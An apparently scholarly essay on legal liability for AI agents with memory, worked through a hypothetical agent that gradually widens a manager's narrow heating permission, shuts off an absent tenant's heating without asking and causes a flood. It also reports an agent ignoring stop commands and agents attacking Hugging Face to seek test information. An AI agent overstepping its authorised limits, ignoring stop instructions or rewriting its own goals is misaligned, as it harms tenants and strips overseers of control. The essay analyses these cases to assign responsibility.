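On day 52, the first two questions are easy to answer. The manager had set the goal of looking after the building, and turning off the heating in an unoccupied flat is a recognisable way to save fuel. The third depends on whether "permissions" means the manager's own words or the agent's notes about them. The answer to the fourth is clearly yes, because the shut-off affected a tenant and the agent did not ask. The step therefore counts as an unauthorised means. Yao's "autonomous drift" is narrower than the usual sense of drift and doesn't cover the heating agent, which drifted in its methods but kept its goal.

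The contractor rule then favours the manager, perhaps too much. Under the Restatement, the right to control how the work is done is enough to make someone an employer, even if they never use that right. A user can normally rewrite an agent's instructions at any time, and this manager had given rules about when to ask. A court that took the analogy seriously might compare the manager to an employer instead of a customer. The shut-off would then resemble a disobedient caretaker's attempt to save the employer money, which falls within the scope of employment.

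The line between means and goals also becomes hard to draw after weeks of small changes. Suppose the manager had asked the agent to keep tenants comfortable without wasting fuel, and its notes had developed like this:

- Week 1: "Turn heating down in unused rooms to save fuel."
- Week 3: "Saving fuel is a priority."
- Week 5: "Aim to use less fuel each week."
- Week 7: "This week's fuel target must be met."

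The agent then turns off a flat's heating to meet the target. Each note follows plausibly from the one before, so the shut-off can be traced back to the manager's goal. But the agent no longer takes comfort into account, and it now treats saving fuel as an end rather than a means. A lawyer could argue either that the agent used an unauthorised means or that it substituted a different goal, and no single log entry would rule out either reading.

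If the agent substituted a different goal, the user's vicarious liability ends and the developer is liable however careful it was. If the agent pursued the authorised goal by unauthorised means, the court still has to examine who controlled what and who was at fault. Two fair descriptions of the same seven weeks can therefore lead to very different results, which is a weakness in the framework.

The stated subgoals are also the agent's own account of what it was doing, and Kolt warns that an agent's recorded reasoning may not reflect how it reached a decision. A vendor could even train its agents to mention the user's goal before every step, which would keep substituted goals out of the logs without making anyone safer. Mukherjee and Chang propose treating the goals a system visibly works towards as a stand-in for intent. An investigator could replay the session and have the agent choose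 between a warm flat and a low fuel bill. If it consistently chose the low bill, even with the tenant at home, that would be good evidence that its goal had changed, although it would not show when.

### A frolic without a weekend

The frolic rule was made for employees with purposes of their own. The driver went to the seaside for pleasure, and it seems unfair to make the employer pay for that. The legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin wrote in 2000 that, outside science fiction, a computer "will not embark on a frolic of its own". Kolt replies that such remarks came decades before today's agents, some of which can deceive their users. However, Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that agents pursue interests of their own.

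The attack on Hugging Face looks more like a frolic than the flooded flat does. OpenAI's agents joined it knowing that it was outside their tasks, but they seem to have been looking for information about a test that OpenAI had set. The rule would not have moved the loss to anyone else, because OpenAI was both the user and the developer.

The victim of a human employee's frolic can still sue the employee, but when an AI agent goes on a frolic, there is no employee to sue. Yao holds the developer liable instead, which may be sensible, since the company that designs an agent can make it check its goals more often. But the frolic rule does not justify that choice, which is a separate decision about who should pay. For an agent like the heating agent, the more natural choice might be the vendor, which designed the memory and the approval system.

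An employee's frolic removes only the employer's liability for the employee's wrong. An employer who hands the van keys to an obviously drunk driver is liable for that decision wherever the driver goes. Similarly, a user can remain liable for careless supervision even if the agent has abandoned the user's goal.

### Does silence enlarge authority?

The vendor could still argue that the manager had come to authorise shut-offs by not objecting to the one on day 34. Contract law allows similar arguments. Courts can treat the way two parties have dealt with each other in the past, called a course of dealing, as evidence of what they meant to agree. Their conduct under the current contract, which American lawyers call a course of performance, can also count. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that American states have adopted for sales and other commercial dealings, applies this idea when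 one side has repeated occasions to perform and the other accepts the performance, knowing about it and having a chance to object. For example, a buyer who accepts Tuesday deliveries for a year under a contract that says Mondays will have trouble rejecting the next one for arriving on a Tuesday.

Agency law gives the vendor some support. Actual authority depends on the principal's conduct as well as their words, and a weekly report gives the manager a chance to object. A human caretaker who reported turning off a flat's heating and heard nothing back might reasonably conclude that the manager didn't mind. Reading silence this way is also practical, because few people would want an agent that asked them to confirm every line of every report.

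But the Code's official commentary excludes a single occasion, so one shut-off is not a pattern. Express terms also normally outweigh conduct, and the manager's instruction to ask before any change affecting tenants still stood. The flat was empty, so the manager could have accepted, at most, shut-offs in empty flats. The manager also knew too little to accept anything more. Under the Restatement, a principal's consent excuses a disloyal agent only if the agent has disclosed the important facts. The heating agent wasn't disloyal, but the same reasoning applies, because the report mentioned the shut-off but not the broad note behind it.

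Silence is also weaker evidence of consent when the report comes from a machine that has been reliable for weeks. People check such machines less, as the Royal Majesty's officers showed, so the manager's silence may only mean that nobody read the report closely. If silence always counted as consent, an agent could widen its own authority by sending reports that nobody has time to read. It might also save a note that the manager had raised no objection, and rely on it later.

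On these facts, the manager has the better argument. But if six reports in a row had each listed a shut-off in an absent tenant's flat, and the manager had opened all six, the vendor could fairly claim that such shut-offs had become accepted practice in the building.

That would affect the manager's and the vendor's rights against each other, but not the tenant's rights, since the tenant had agreed to nothing. It could help the tenant because, as Kolt explains, a principal is liable for an agent's wrongful act if the act was within the agent's actual authority or the principal ratified it. The more the manager accepted, the stronger the case for treating the shut-off as the manager's own act.

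Agency law has another rule about silence, called estoppel, which protects people who rely on a false impression. Suppose the heating agent had told a plumber that the manager would pay for draining the pipes, and the manager saw the message and didn't correct it. The plumber could probably claim the fee after doing the work, by analogy with the rule for human agents. The tenant went away without relying on any such impression.

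### What California's AB 316 leaves open

Defendants in California cannot argue that the agent was doing nobody's work, because AB 316 bars them from blaming the AI's autonomy. The law firm Baker Botts calls this prohibition narrow. It does not make anyone automatically liable, so the tenant would still need a ground for the claim. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill cites the state's existing rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care.

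The statute, printed in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, expressly lets defendants raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and present evidence that "any other person or entity" was comparatively at fault. In the heating case, the vendor could argue that a fix begun on day 41 would have come too late, and that the manager had ignored a warning. The manager could argue that they had permitted only small changes and that the vendor had known about the fault. The developer could say that it had no reason to expect this weakness. None of them could ask a jury to assign part of the fault to the agent, which is probably neither a person nor an entity in the statute's sense.

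AB 316 may also make Yao's frolic rule hard to use in California. A user who argues that the agent abandoned the user's goal and pursued another comes close to the defence the statute forbids. The user would be safer arguing that the vendor was at fault for selling an agent that could change its goal without notifying anyone. The statute allows this argument, which relies on the same facts but requires the user to identify a company that did something wrong.

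The statute gives less guidance when several companies' agents work together. If the heating agent had passed the job to another company's energy-saving agent, which had then turned off the heating, no human would have chosen that second agent. Srinivasan argues that this breaks the chain of authority on which an employer's liability depends, and that AB 316 does not settle how to divide responsibility among the companies. Among other remedies, Srinivasan suggests presuming that the developer of the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility, unless the developer can show otherwise.

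## What care does the law expect from each party while the agent runs?

AB 316 stops defendants from blaming the agent, but a tenant who sues for negligence must still show that somebody was careless. Carelessness often happens in a single moment, such as when a driver glances at a phone. The heating agent ran for 52 days, while its memory and what people knew about it changed, so ignoring its memory file could be reasonable in the second week but careless in the seventh.

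### How precisely must someone foresee the harm?

Negligence covers only foreseeable dangers, so the parties will argue over how broadly to describe this one. The tenant would say that agents with memory sometimes exceed their permissions and damage property. The vendor would say that probably nobody could have foreseen five notes about thermostats turning into a general permission just before a frost, while a tenant was away.

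Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, explains that American courts consider foreseeability at three stages, with different degrees of precision:

- **Duty.** A judge decides whether the defendant owed the plaintiff any care. Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability here. New York courts look closely at the facts, so a judge can dismiss a claim before a jury hears it.
- **Breach.** A jury asks whether a reasonable person would have foreseen a risk of harm, which need not be the exact injury. If two friends drive home equally drunk and one hits a mailbox while the other kills two teenagers, they were equally negligent.
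- **Proximate cause.** The injury must be of the same general kind as the foreseeable risk. A claim can fail if the chain of events was too unexpected.

The main argument for requiring precision is that people can guard only against dangers they can picture. Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, whom Abungu cites, add that liability for unforeseeable harm is unlikely to make anyone more careful. Precision also protects defendants from being judged in hindsight.

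Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that only the category of harm has to be foreseeable, even when the software is unpredictable. Everyone knows that AI systems make errors, and the consequences are usually obvious from the task. A self-driving car may hit something, and a heating agent may leave a flat too cold. Herbosch accepts that the consequences could become less obvious as systems take on more kinds of task. This matters more now that one agent may handle heating, email and payments, but frozen pipes are still an obvious risk of letting it control the heating.

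Abungu also argues that it would be unfair for developers to escape liability because their agents are unpredictable, since the developers chose that unpredictability. They choose models whose workings nobody can follow, because these perform better than simpler ones, and they choose to let them act unsupervised. Abungu therefore wants judges to accept, at the duty stage, that an agent may foreseeably injure people if it is misused, malfunctions or departs from human intentions. Juries would still examine the details at the later stages.

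This proposal covers only personal injury claims against developers, so it would not help the tenant, who lost belongings. One weakness in the argument for it is that the simpler models Abungu mentions, such as decision trees, could not do most of what agents do, so a developer may have had to choose between an opaque agent and no agent.

British courts have long been generous to injured people on this point. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A boy knocked one into the hole, and the explosion burned him badly. The explosion was unforeseeable, but burns were an obvious danger of unattended lamps, so his claim succeeded.

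How specifically a party had to foresee the agent's mistake may depend on which precaution the tenant says was missing. A confirmation step before every shut-off protects tenants whatever the reason for the mistake, so the vendor only had to foresee that the agent might wrongly turn off the heating. A memory review protects tenants only against bad notes, so to blame the manager for skipping one, the tenant would have to show that a manager could have foreseen notes growing broader than the original permission.

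### How new findings change the answer

A research result or an accident can make a danger foreseeable, or show that a precaution is cheaper or more effective than people thought. The table shows how this applies to the drift research and to two events in the heating case.

| What became known | What follows from it | Precaution it supports |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025: agents lose sight of a goal in long simulations | Short tests can miss faults | Developer: test over long periods |
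| October 2025: reminders reduce drift | A partial remedy is cheap | Vendor: repeat standing rules |
| February 2026: Summer Yue's agent loses an instruction | Compaction can remove a user's condition | Vendor: store conditions outside the summary |
| May 2026: routine chats loosen stored permissions | A narrow permission can grow | Vendor: let users compare notes with their own words |
| June 2026: rules in the system message survive compaction | Where a rule is stored matters | Vendor: store house rules there |
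| Day 34: the report lists an unapproved shut-off | This agent may turn off heating without asking | User: ask why, or pause the agent |
| Day 41: the vendor finds that memories over-generalise | Its own product has the fault | Vendor: warn customers and limit the agent |

In the study of 57 real working sessions, the agents' manner had shifted by the first checkpoint and did not keep shifting. A vendor could cite this in its defense as evidence that longer sessions need no extra checks, though the study mostly measured tone and preferences.

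A single paper does not immediately change the standard of care. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* proposes a central database of AI failures. A type of failure would become a known risk once it had appeared there often enough, and ignorance of the database would be no defence. Without such a database, courts have to decide how quickly each party should have learned of a finding, and they would probably give a building manager more time than a vendor.

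### The Learned Hand formula

Foreseeing a danger does not settle how much effort it deserves. American lawyers often turn to *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while the employee in charge of it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that leaving out a precaution is careless if:

- B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so it is more accurate to compare B with the expected loss the precaution would prevent.

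Suppose the manager considers reviewing the heating agent's memory every week. The figures are invented, apart from the €40,000 loss:

- The review takes 15 minutes, which costs €10 at €40 an hour.
- It would prevent 80% of floods.
- It is therefore worth doing if the weekly chance of a flood is above €10 ÷ (0.8 × €40,000), or 1 in 3,200.

Now suppose that the chance rises as winter sets in and the agent's notes accumulate:

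| Week | Chance of a flood that week | Expected loss prevented | Is a €10 review due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 40,000 | €0.80 | No |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | €4 | No |
| 5 | 1 in 4,000 | €8 | No |
| 6 | 1 in 2,000 | €16 | Yes |
| 8 | 1 in 1,000 | €32 | Yes |

On these figures, the duty to review the memory begins in week 6. The duty to take a cheaper precaution begins sooner. If the agent asked the manager before every shut-off, answering might take a minute a week, or about €0.67. If this also prevented 80% of floods, it would be worth doing from the first week.

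P must be the chance a careful person would have estimated at the time. The invented replays of day 52 can't provide this estimate, because they started with all five notes in place and the manager did not know about the notes. The manager might reasonably have put the weekly chance at 1 in 40,000 until the report on day 34, and much higher afterwards. A duty can therefore begin partway through a session because the danger has grown or because somebody has received a sign of it.

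Courts rarely have such numbers. Htin argues that B is largely undefined for AI, so a court may infer from the accident itself that somebody was careless. Keating objects that people deserve more protection from physical injury than a comparison of costs and benefits gives them. The formula is still useful for a loss like the tenant's, because each side has to name a particular precaution and estimate its cost and the harm it would have prevented.

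### The developer: test for weeks, not hours

According to Herbosch, software developers have two main duties, which are to make the product reliable and to tell people how to use it reliably. The law does not require perfection, because further training and testing eventually cost more than they are worth. Reliability also has no single measure. The heating agent can go wrong by asking for approval it doesn't need or by acting without approval it does need. A needless request wastes a minute, but an unapproved action can flood a flat, so a developer should not count the two errors equally.

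An hour-long test is weak evidence of how an agent will behave over a whole winter. A developer can use Al-Tawaha and colleagues' method to check whether an agent becomes less safe as its memory fills. The easiest tests to run cover faults that researchers have already described. For example, a developer could ask a model to summarise "small thermostat changes need no approval" a thousand times and count how often "small" disappears.

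Abungu points out that courts do not treat industry custom as conclusive, because a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. A developer may therefore still be negligent even if its competitors don't run such tests either. Htin would go further and presume a developer negligent after an unexplained harm, unless it had followed a recognised standard such as the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency. According to Htin, Texas already protects developers who follow that framework. Htin's rule would give developers a clear target, but a company might complete the paperwork without ever testing an agent for longer than a day.

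The developer in the heating case supplied the model but not the memory software. Its most important duty may have been to tell the vendor about any weakness its tests had found in the model, since the vendor could then have designed the memory software to compensate.

### The vendor: confirm, show, alert and act

Under Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard, an agent should ask before any high-risk action. But an agent that asks about everything causes "alert fatigue", where people dismiss so many unimportant warnings that they start to overlook important ones. Herbosch warns that companies can make this worse by issuing excessive warnings to protect themselves. The heating agent should therefore ask about shut-offs but not about changes of two degrees. Htin recommends deliberate friction for serious decisions, meaning the user must take an active step before the system continues. For example,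 before approving a shut-off, the manager might have to enter the night's forecast temperature and say whether anyone lives in the flat.

The vendor also determines how hard it is to review the memory. If its software showed each permission note next to the message it came from, a review might take two minutes instead of fifteen and cost €1.33 instead of €10. On the figures above, the manager's duty to review would then begin by week 3 instead of week 6. Better design by the vendor can therefore increase the care the law expects of the user. Alerts can have the same effect, because a manager has less excuse for missing an unapproved shut-off if the agent reports it in a separate message.

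Once the vendor knew about the fault on day 41, it had to respond. Htin compares leaving a known fault in software to failing to recall a defective car, and notes that a software update costs far less than a recall. In the earlier example of 5,000 buildings, the vendor's delay created an expected loss of €40,000. Suppose the vendor has two quick remedies, with invented costs:

- An email telling managers which notes to delete costs €500. If it prevents a quarter of the floods, it saves €10,000.
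- A temporary rule that agents must ask before any shut-off costs €5,000. If it prevents nine-tenths of the floods, it saves €36,000.

Either would be worth doing by itself. With the temporary rule in place, the vendor could reasonably have spent two months testing a permanent fix. Without either, the eleven-day delay before the flood was long enough to be careless.

### The user: read, renew and stop

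Herbosch, who calls the user the "deployer", explains that users owe other people the same care whether or not they use an agent. If they use one, they must choose a suitable agent and supervise it diligently. For example, a building manager must take reasonable care that tenants' pipes don't freeze, whoever or whatever controls the heating.

How much supervision is reasonable depends on what the user can understand. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, argues that users should be more accountable the better they can make an informed decision about using an AI system. A professional manager whom the vendor has specifically warned should therefore supervise the agent more closely than a pensioner who uses the same agent to heat a bungalow.

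Reading the weekly report is the easiest duty to justify, since a one-page report takes only a couple of minutes.

Permissions also need renewing. The manager's permission on day 9 had no end date. If it had lapsed after 30 days, the agent would have had to ask again on day 39, and the manager would have given a new answer about what was allowed. This works only if the old notes lapse too, so the vendor has to build expiry into the software. A change in circumstances, such as the first frost, is also a good reason to renew a permission early.

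A user who sees an agent exceed its permissions should be ready to stop it. Yue's agent ignored several messages telling it to stop, so a vendor must provide a control that works even when the agent ignores instructions. If the agent manages a building's heating, stopping it should also return the heating to a safe temperature so that no flat is left unheated. A manager who has such a control, sees several unapproved shut-offs and lets the agent continue will have trouble arguing that the flood was an accident.

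### What if nobody can supervise the agent?

Htin objects that a duty to supervise is meaningless if people cannot fulfil it. People pay less attention to machines that usually work, as the Royal Majesty's officers did, and some systems produce results that no human can check. A hospital may use AI because it detects tumours that doctors can't see. The burden of checking its answers is then effectively infinite, so under the Hand formula nobody is negligent for not checking. Htin argues that if a statute requires the check anyway, people will fail to do it and be blamed for a badly designed system.

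But a person can also be at fault for using the agent at all. Herbosch argues that when supervision is not feasible, courts should look at the decision to use the agent and to keep relying on it. For example, a court can judge a manager's decision to let an agent control tenants' heating when the manager knows that nobody can follow what it is doing.

Using such an agent is still not always careless, because giving it up also has a cost. Suppose the agent saves the manager €100 a week and exposes a tenant to an expected loss of €40 a week. Under the Hand formula, the manager may keep using it. But the manager could also limit it to setting temperatures between 16 and 22 degrees and prevent it from turning the heating off. If these limits added €5 a week to the fuel bill and removed nearly all the risk, the manager would have to impose them by week 5, when the expected loss is €10. An agent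 that nobody can supervise should therefore usually have fewer powers.

The objection is weaker in the heating case because a person can read the note "no confirmation needed for heating changes" and see what is wrong with it. The difficulty is getting a busy manager to read the note, and the vendor can make that easier. Htin agrees, and would hold companies negligent for giving someone a supervisor's job without designing the system so that the person can do it.

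### Can negligence law do the job?

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main basis for suing companies that develop foundation models, the general-purpose models behind today's agents. Ramakrishnan thinks that models with so many uses need an equally general rule. A duty of reasonable care applies whether a company sells a model, releases it for anyone to download, lets thieves copy it or uses it only internally. Product liability law would be hard to apply to internal use, which is how the attack on Hugging Face began. Under negligence law, courts can also consider a model's benefits to the wider public, which stricter rules might discourage.

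The defence is qualified partly because negligence law rarely covers purely financial or emotional harm. If an AI sales agent cheats a customer, the customer may have no negligence claim against the developer, however careless it was. Ramakrishnan would extend the developer's duty to behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* offers some support for this. In that case, New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank for failing to supervise an employee who had defrauded an outsider. The court stressed that the bank knew or should have known of the risk from the employee's past behaviour. Ramakrishnan argues that fraud by AI agents is similarly foreseeable, because models have already deceived people in published tests.

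The tenant doesn't need this extension, because ruined belongings are property damage. It would matter if the agent had overcharged the tenant instead.

Plaintiffs may also struggle to prove carelessness. They need expert witnesses, and many of the best experts used to work for the leading developers or depend on them for access to models. Ramakrishnan proposes letting juries find a developer negligent without further evidence of carelessness when its model has clearly malfunctioned. Courts already allow a similar inference for accidents that ordinarily result from negligence. Turning off a tenant's heating in a frost without asking would probably count as a malfunction. But the malfunction would not show whether the fault lay in the developer's model or the vendor's memory software, so the rule would be less useful when several companies built the agent.

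Ramakrishnan concedes that better rules would leave two serious problems. First, fear of liability can discourage companies from investigating dangers and disclosing what they find. The heating vendor had to act because it had discovered the fault, but it could have pleaded ignorance if it had never looked. A court can ask what such a vendor should have known, though the tenant would have to prove what tests would have shown if someone had run them. Second, a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns, and one facing ruin may take even bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. Ramakrishnan therefore calls for regulators or independent experts with the power to check developers' work before harm occurs.

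In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents pose to third parties. If the developer, the vendor and the manager had all taken every precaution worth its cost, and the pipes had burst anyway, the tenant's negligence claim would fail. Only a rule that did not depend on fault, such as strict liability, could make one of them pay the €40,000.

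## Who answers for a product that changes while it is used?

If nobody was careless, the tenant could still try product liability law, which generally makes the manufacturer of a defective product pay for the harm it causes, however careful the manufacturer was. Courts have traditionally judged a product as it was at the time of sale. A carmaker is liable if the brakes fail because of a crack that was there when the car left the factory, but not if they fail because the owner never replaced the worn pads.

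That is fair for brakes, because a carmaker has little control over a car it has sold, but it suits an agent with memory poorly. When the vendor supplied the heating agent, its memory was empty, and it would have asked before turning off anyone's heating. By day 52 it no longer asked. The vendor could argue that the product was safe when sold and that weeks of use made it dangerous.

The tenant's best reply is that the defect was in the software that turned a narrow permission into a broad one. That software probably existed at the time of sale, even though the five notes did not. A ladder with glue that weakens in damp weather is defective from the start, even if it holds for a month. This reply fails if the fault arose later, for example in an update or when the developer replaced the model.

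### The new European rules

The European Union has replaced its 1985 product liability directive, partly because of AI. The new one, Directive 2024/2853, covers products that first reach the EU market, or first go into service there, from 9 December 2026, and the old one still covers earlier products. For an agent that runs as an online service, the relevant date could be the day the vendor launched it or the day the manager signed up, so a flood in January 2027 might fall under either directive.

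A directive takes effect through national law, and the member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass the necessary laws. If a country misses the deadline, the tenant generally could not rely on the Directive itself against a private company, although judges there should interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

The recitals to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024, the text prepared for signature) explain the rules but are not rules themselves. They settle an old argument by treating software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and they count the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Information is not a product, however, so the vendor might compare the agent's notes to the text of an e-book. The tenant would answer that the defect was in the software that wrote the notes and acted on them.

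Free and open-source software falls outside the Directive if nobody supplies it commercially. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for defects in the software.

The Directive also compensates only people, not companies, and only for certain losses:

| Loss | Does the Directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| The tenant's furniture and clothes | Yes |
| A laptop the tenant uses for both work and private life | Yes |
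| A camera the tenant uses only for a photography business | No |
| Private photos that an agent deletes | Yes, including the cost of recovering them |
| A work inbox that an agent deletes | No |
| Rent overcharged by €5 a week | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Burst pipes that belong to a property company | No |

The Directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised, and discrimination or a breach of privacy is not enough by itself. Much of the harm an office agent could do is therefore outside the Directive, including losses from a bad contract like the one Sebastian Heyneman's agent accepted. Victims may have claims under other national laws, but they often have to prove fault.

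### When does a changing product become defective?

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, including the effect of any ability "to continue to learn or acquire new features" after the product reaches the market.

Under the recital on this point, a manufacturer who designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the resulting harm. This applies however the machine stores what it has learned, and written notes can produce such behaviour, just as retraining can. The vendor could therefore be liable even if it argues that the heating agent never learned anything because only its notes changed, not its model. Matthias thought it unjust to blame the maker of a learning lift for an error the maker could not predict, but the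 Directive can make that maker pay compensation without assigning blame.

The manager's inattention would be unlikely to relieve the vendor of liability. A manufacturer has to allow for reasonably foreseeable use, which, according to the recitals, includes mistakes people make when they lose concentration. Skimming a weekly report is such a mistake. A manufacturer also cannot make a defective product safe by listing everything that might go wrong, so a line in the terms of service about agents exceeding their permissions would not be enough.

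Article 7 also changes which date a court uses to judge the product. If the manufacturer keeps control after the sale, that date is when its control ends. An agent that runs on the vendor's servers may never leave the vendor's control.

The vendor gets some protection, because releasing a better version does not by itself make the earlier one defective. Without that rule, a vendor might hesitate to fix a fault for fear of creating evidence against itself.

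### Do the manager's instructions modify the agent?

Article 8 makes the manufacturer liable, which here means the vendor. The developer is also liable if its model was a defective component that made the agent defective, but it has a defence if the defect came from the vendor's design or instructions. The developer could therefore be liable if the model dropped the word "small" by itself, but probably not if the vendor's software had instructed the model to shorten every permission to six words.

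Someone else can also take on a manufacturer's liability, by substantially modifying a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplying it or putting it into service. Product safety rules may define what "substantial" means. Where they don't, the change must meet two conditions:

- It alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
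- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

The vendor could argue that the manager modified the agent by instructing it. After the remark on day 9, the agent asked for approval less often, which changed its performance and increased the risk. The manager also used the agent for business. Since the recitals treat a substantially modified product as a new one, continuing to use it might count as putting it into service. The argument would be stronger if the manager had given the agent 400 instructions over a winter, because the vendor could hardly have chosen or checked them all.

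The manager has the better argument, though. Customers buy an agent with memory to follow instructions and remember them, so giving it instructions is ordinary use. The manager permitted only small changes, not what the agent eventually did, and the vendor's software widened that permission. The vendor had designed the system and could still update it, so the widening was hardly outside its control.

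Under the vendor's argument, a vendor that had never considered how permissions might grow would also be better off than one that had, because a change is substantial only if it was not foreseen in the initial risk assessment.

Under the recitals, an AI system's continuous learning can amount to a substantial modification. But the original manufacturer stays liable if the change happens within its control. Calling the five notes a modification would therefore probably not help the vendor. It might hurt the vendor, because a substantial modification starts a new ten-year period for bringing claims.

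The manager would be at greater legal risk after using or changing the agent in a way the vendor had not designed it for. Suppose the manager installs another company's plug-in that removes the confirmation step, or connects an agent meant for flats to the heating of a hospital ward. Under the recitals, a vendor does not consent to a plug-in merely by making it technically possible to install one. Either act might make the manager count as the manufacturer of the modified agent, and the manager would then be liable however careful they had been.

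### Can the vendor say that the defect came later?

Under Article 11, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. Slow change seems to favour this defence most. But the manufacturer can't use it if the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification, when that cause is within its control. The heating vendor controlled the memory software throughout, so the defence would probably fail.

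The missing update matters from day 41, when the vendor learned of the fault. According to its recitals, the Directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates. But if a vendor could have supplied a necessary update and did not, it can't escape liability by showing that its product was safe at first. If the vendor had released a fix on day 45 and the manager had refused to install it, the vendor would have a better case.

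A vendor has a separate defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That includes the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, even if the vendor didn't have it. The defence would be hard to use after May 2026, when Xu and colleagues showed that routine conversations can loosen an agent's stored permissions. It would be harder still after day 41, because by then the vendor itself had discovered the fault while the agent was still under its control. Member states can also keep existing laws that exclude this defence, or remove it for particular kinds of product.

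### American product law

American product liability is mostly state law, and a court must first accept that an agent is a product, as Judge Conway did for parts of the chatbot in *Garcia*. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement volume on product liability, whether a product is defective still depends on its condition at the time of sale. Its design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. California and some other states also let a plaintiff prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

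The tenant could propose an agent that keeps the manager's exact words beside each note, or one that asks before every shut-off. The court would then compare the costs and benefits of these designs, much as it would under the Hand formula. Strict liability for a design can therefore be close to negligence, although the court examines the product rather than the company's conduct.

A plaintiff can also sue over inadequate warnings. The vendor could not have warned at the time of sale about a fault that nobody could then have foreseen, but many states recognise a further duty to warn after the sale. Under the Restatement, this duty depends on what a reasonable seller would do, and four considerations matter. On day 41, using the earlier figures, all of them point towards a warning:

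- The vendor knew of a substantial risk.
- It could identify its customers, who presumably did not know about the fault.
- An email would reach them, and they could act on it by deleting notes.
- The email would cost €500 and prevent €10,000 of expected losses.

The vendor could reasonably take a few days to confirm the fault before alarming the managers of 5,000 buildings, but eleven days is hard to justify in the middle of winter.

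The Restatement does not generally make a seller recall or repair a product unless a statute or regulation requires it, or the seller has started a recall and handled it carelessly. The rule suits products that customers would have to send back. An agent's vendor can update every copy overnight, and a court might eventually expect it to fix defects that way. For now, an American tenant has a stronger claim over the missing warning than over the delayed fix.

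### Three bills in Congress

Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, the oldest of the three main bills proposing federal rules, on 30 September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). On the Drug and Device Law blog, Bexis (2025) lists four grounds for a claim under the Act: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition.

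A victim would not always have to identify the defect. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a court could infer a design defect if the incident was the kind that such a defect ordinarily causes, unless other causes were solely responsible. This would help a victim when the fault is spread across five notes. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, deployers would be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. The heating manager did not misuse the agent, so the vendor would again have to argue that instructions are modifications.

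The second bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, comes from Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy and deals with hacking. It would amend the main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to 葉's Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (2026). Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack and had not put reasonable safeguards in place. Operators would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) summarizes this as liability for companies that design agents recklessly and users who deploy them recklessly.

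Reports differ on whether the senators have introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, writes that they have, whereas LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, writes that they plan to.

Democratic Representative Lori Trahan released the third bill, the CLAIM Act, as a draft in October 2026. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Of the three bills, this one would help the tenant most, provided its definition of a developer includes the vendor.

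| Bill | Latest known status | What it would mean in the heating case |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in September 2025 | The tenant could bring a federal product liability claim |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced in September 2026 | Probably nothing, because the agent hacked nobody |
| CLAIM Act | Draft released in October 2026 | A developer could be liable without carelessness |

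Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, will lapse, although its sponsors can introduce it again.

The White House would rather rely on existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, also thinks existing liability laws work better than new rules. Also in September, AI executives signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". But lawsuits can keep companies careful only if victims have a good chance of winning.

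### Should liability be strict?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston whom Stanciuc quotes, warns that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". For example, the main federal hacking law requires intent. If an agent breaks into a computer on its own initiative, the people at the company may not have intended the break-in, and the law does not treat the agent as someone who can commit a crime.

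Weil's warning applies less to the heating case, because the tenant can sue for negligence or over a defective product. The gap is wider for purely financial losses and for accidents that happen even though everyone took reasonable care.

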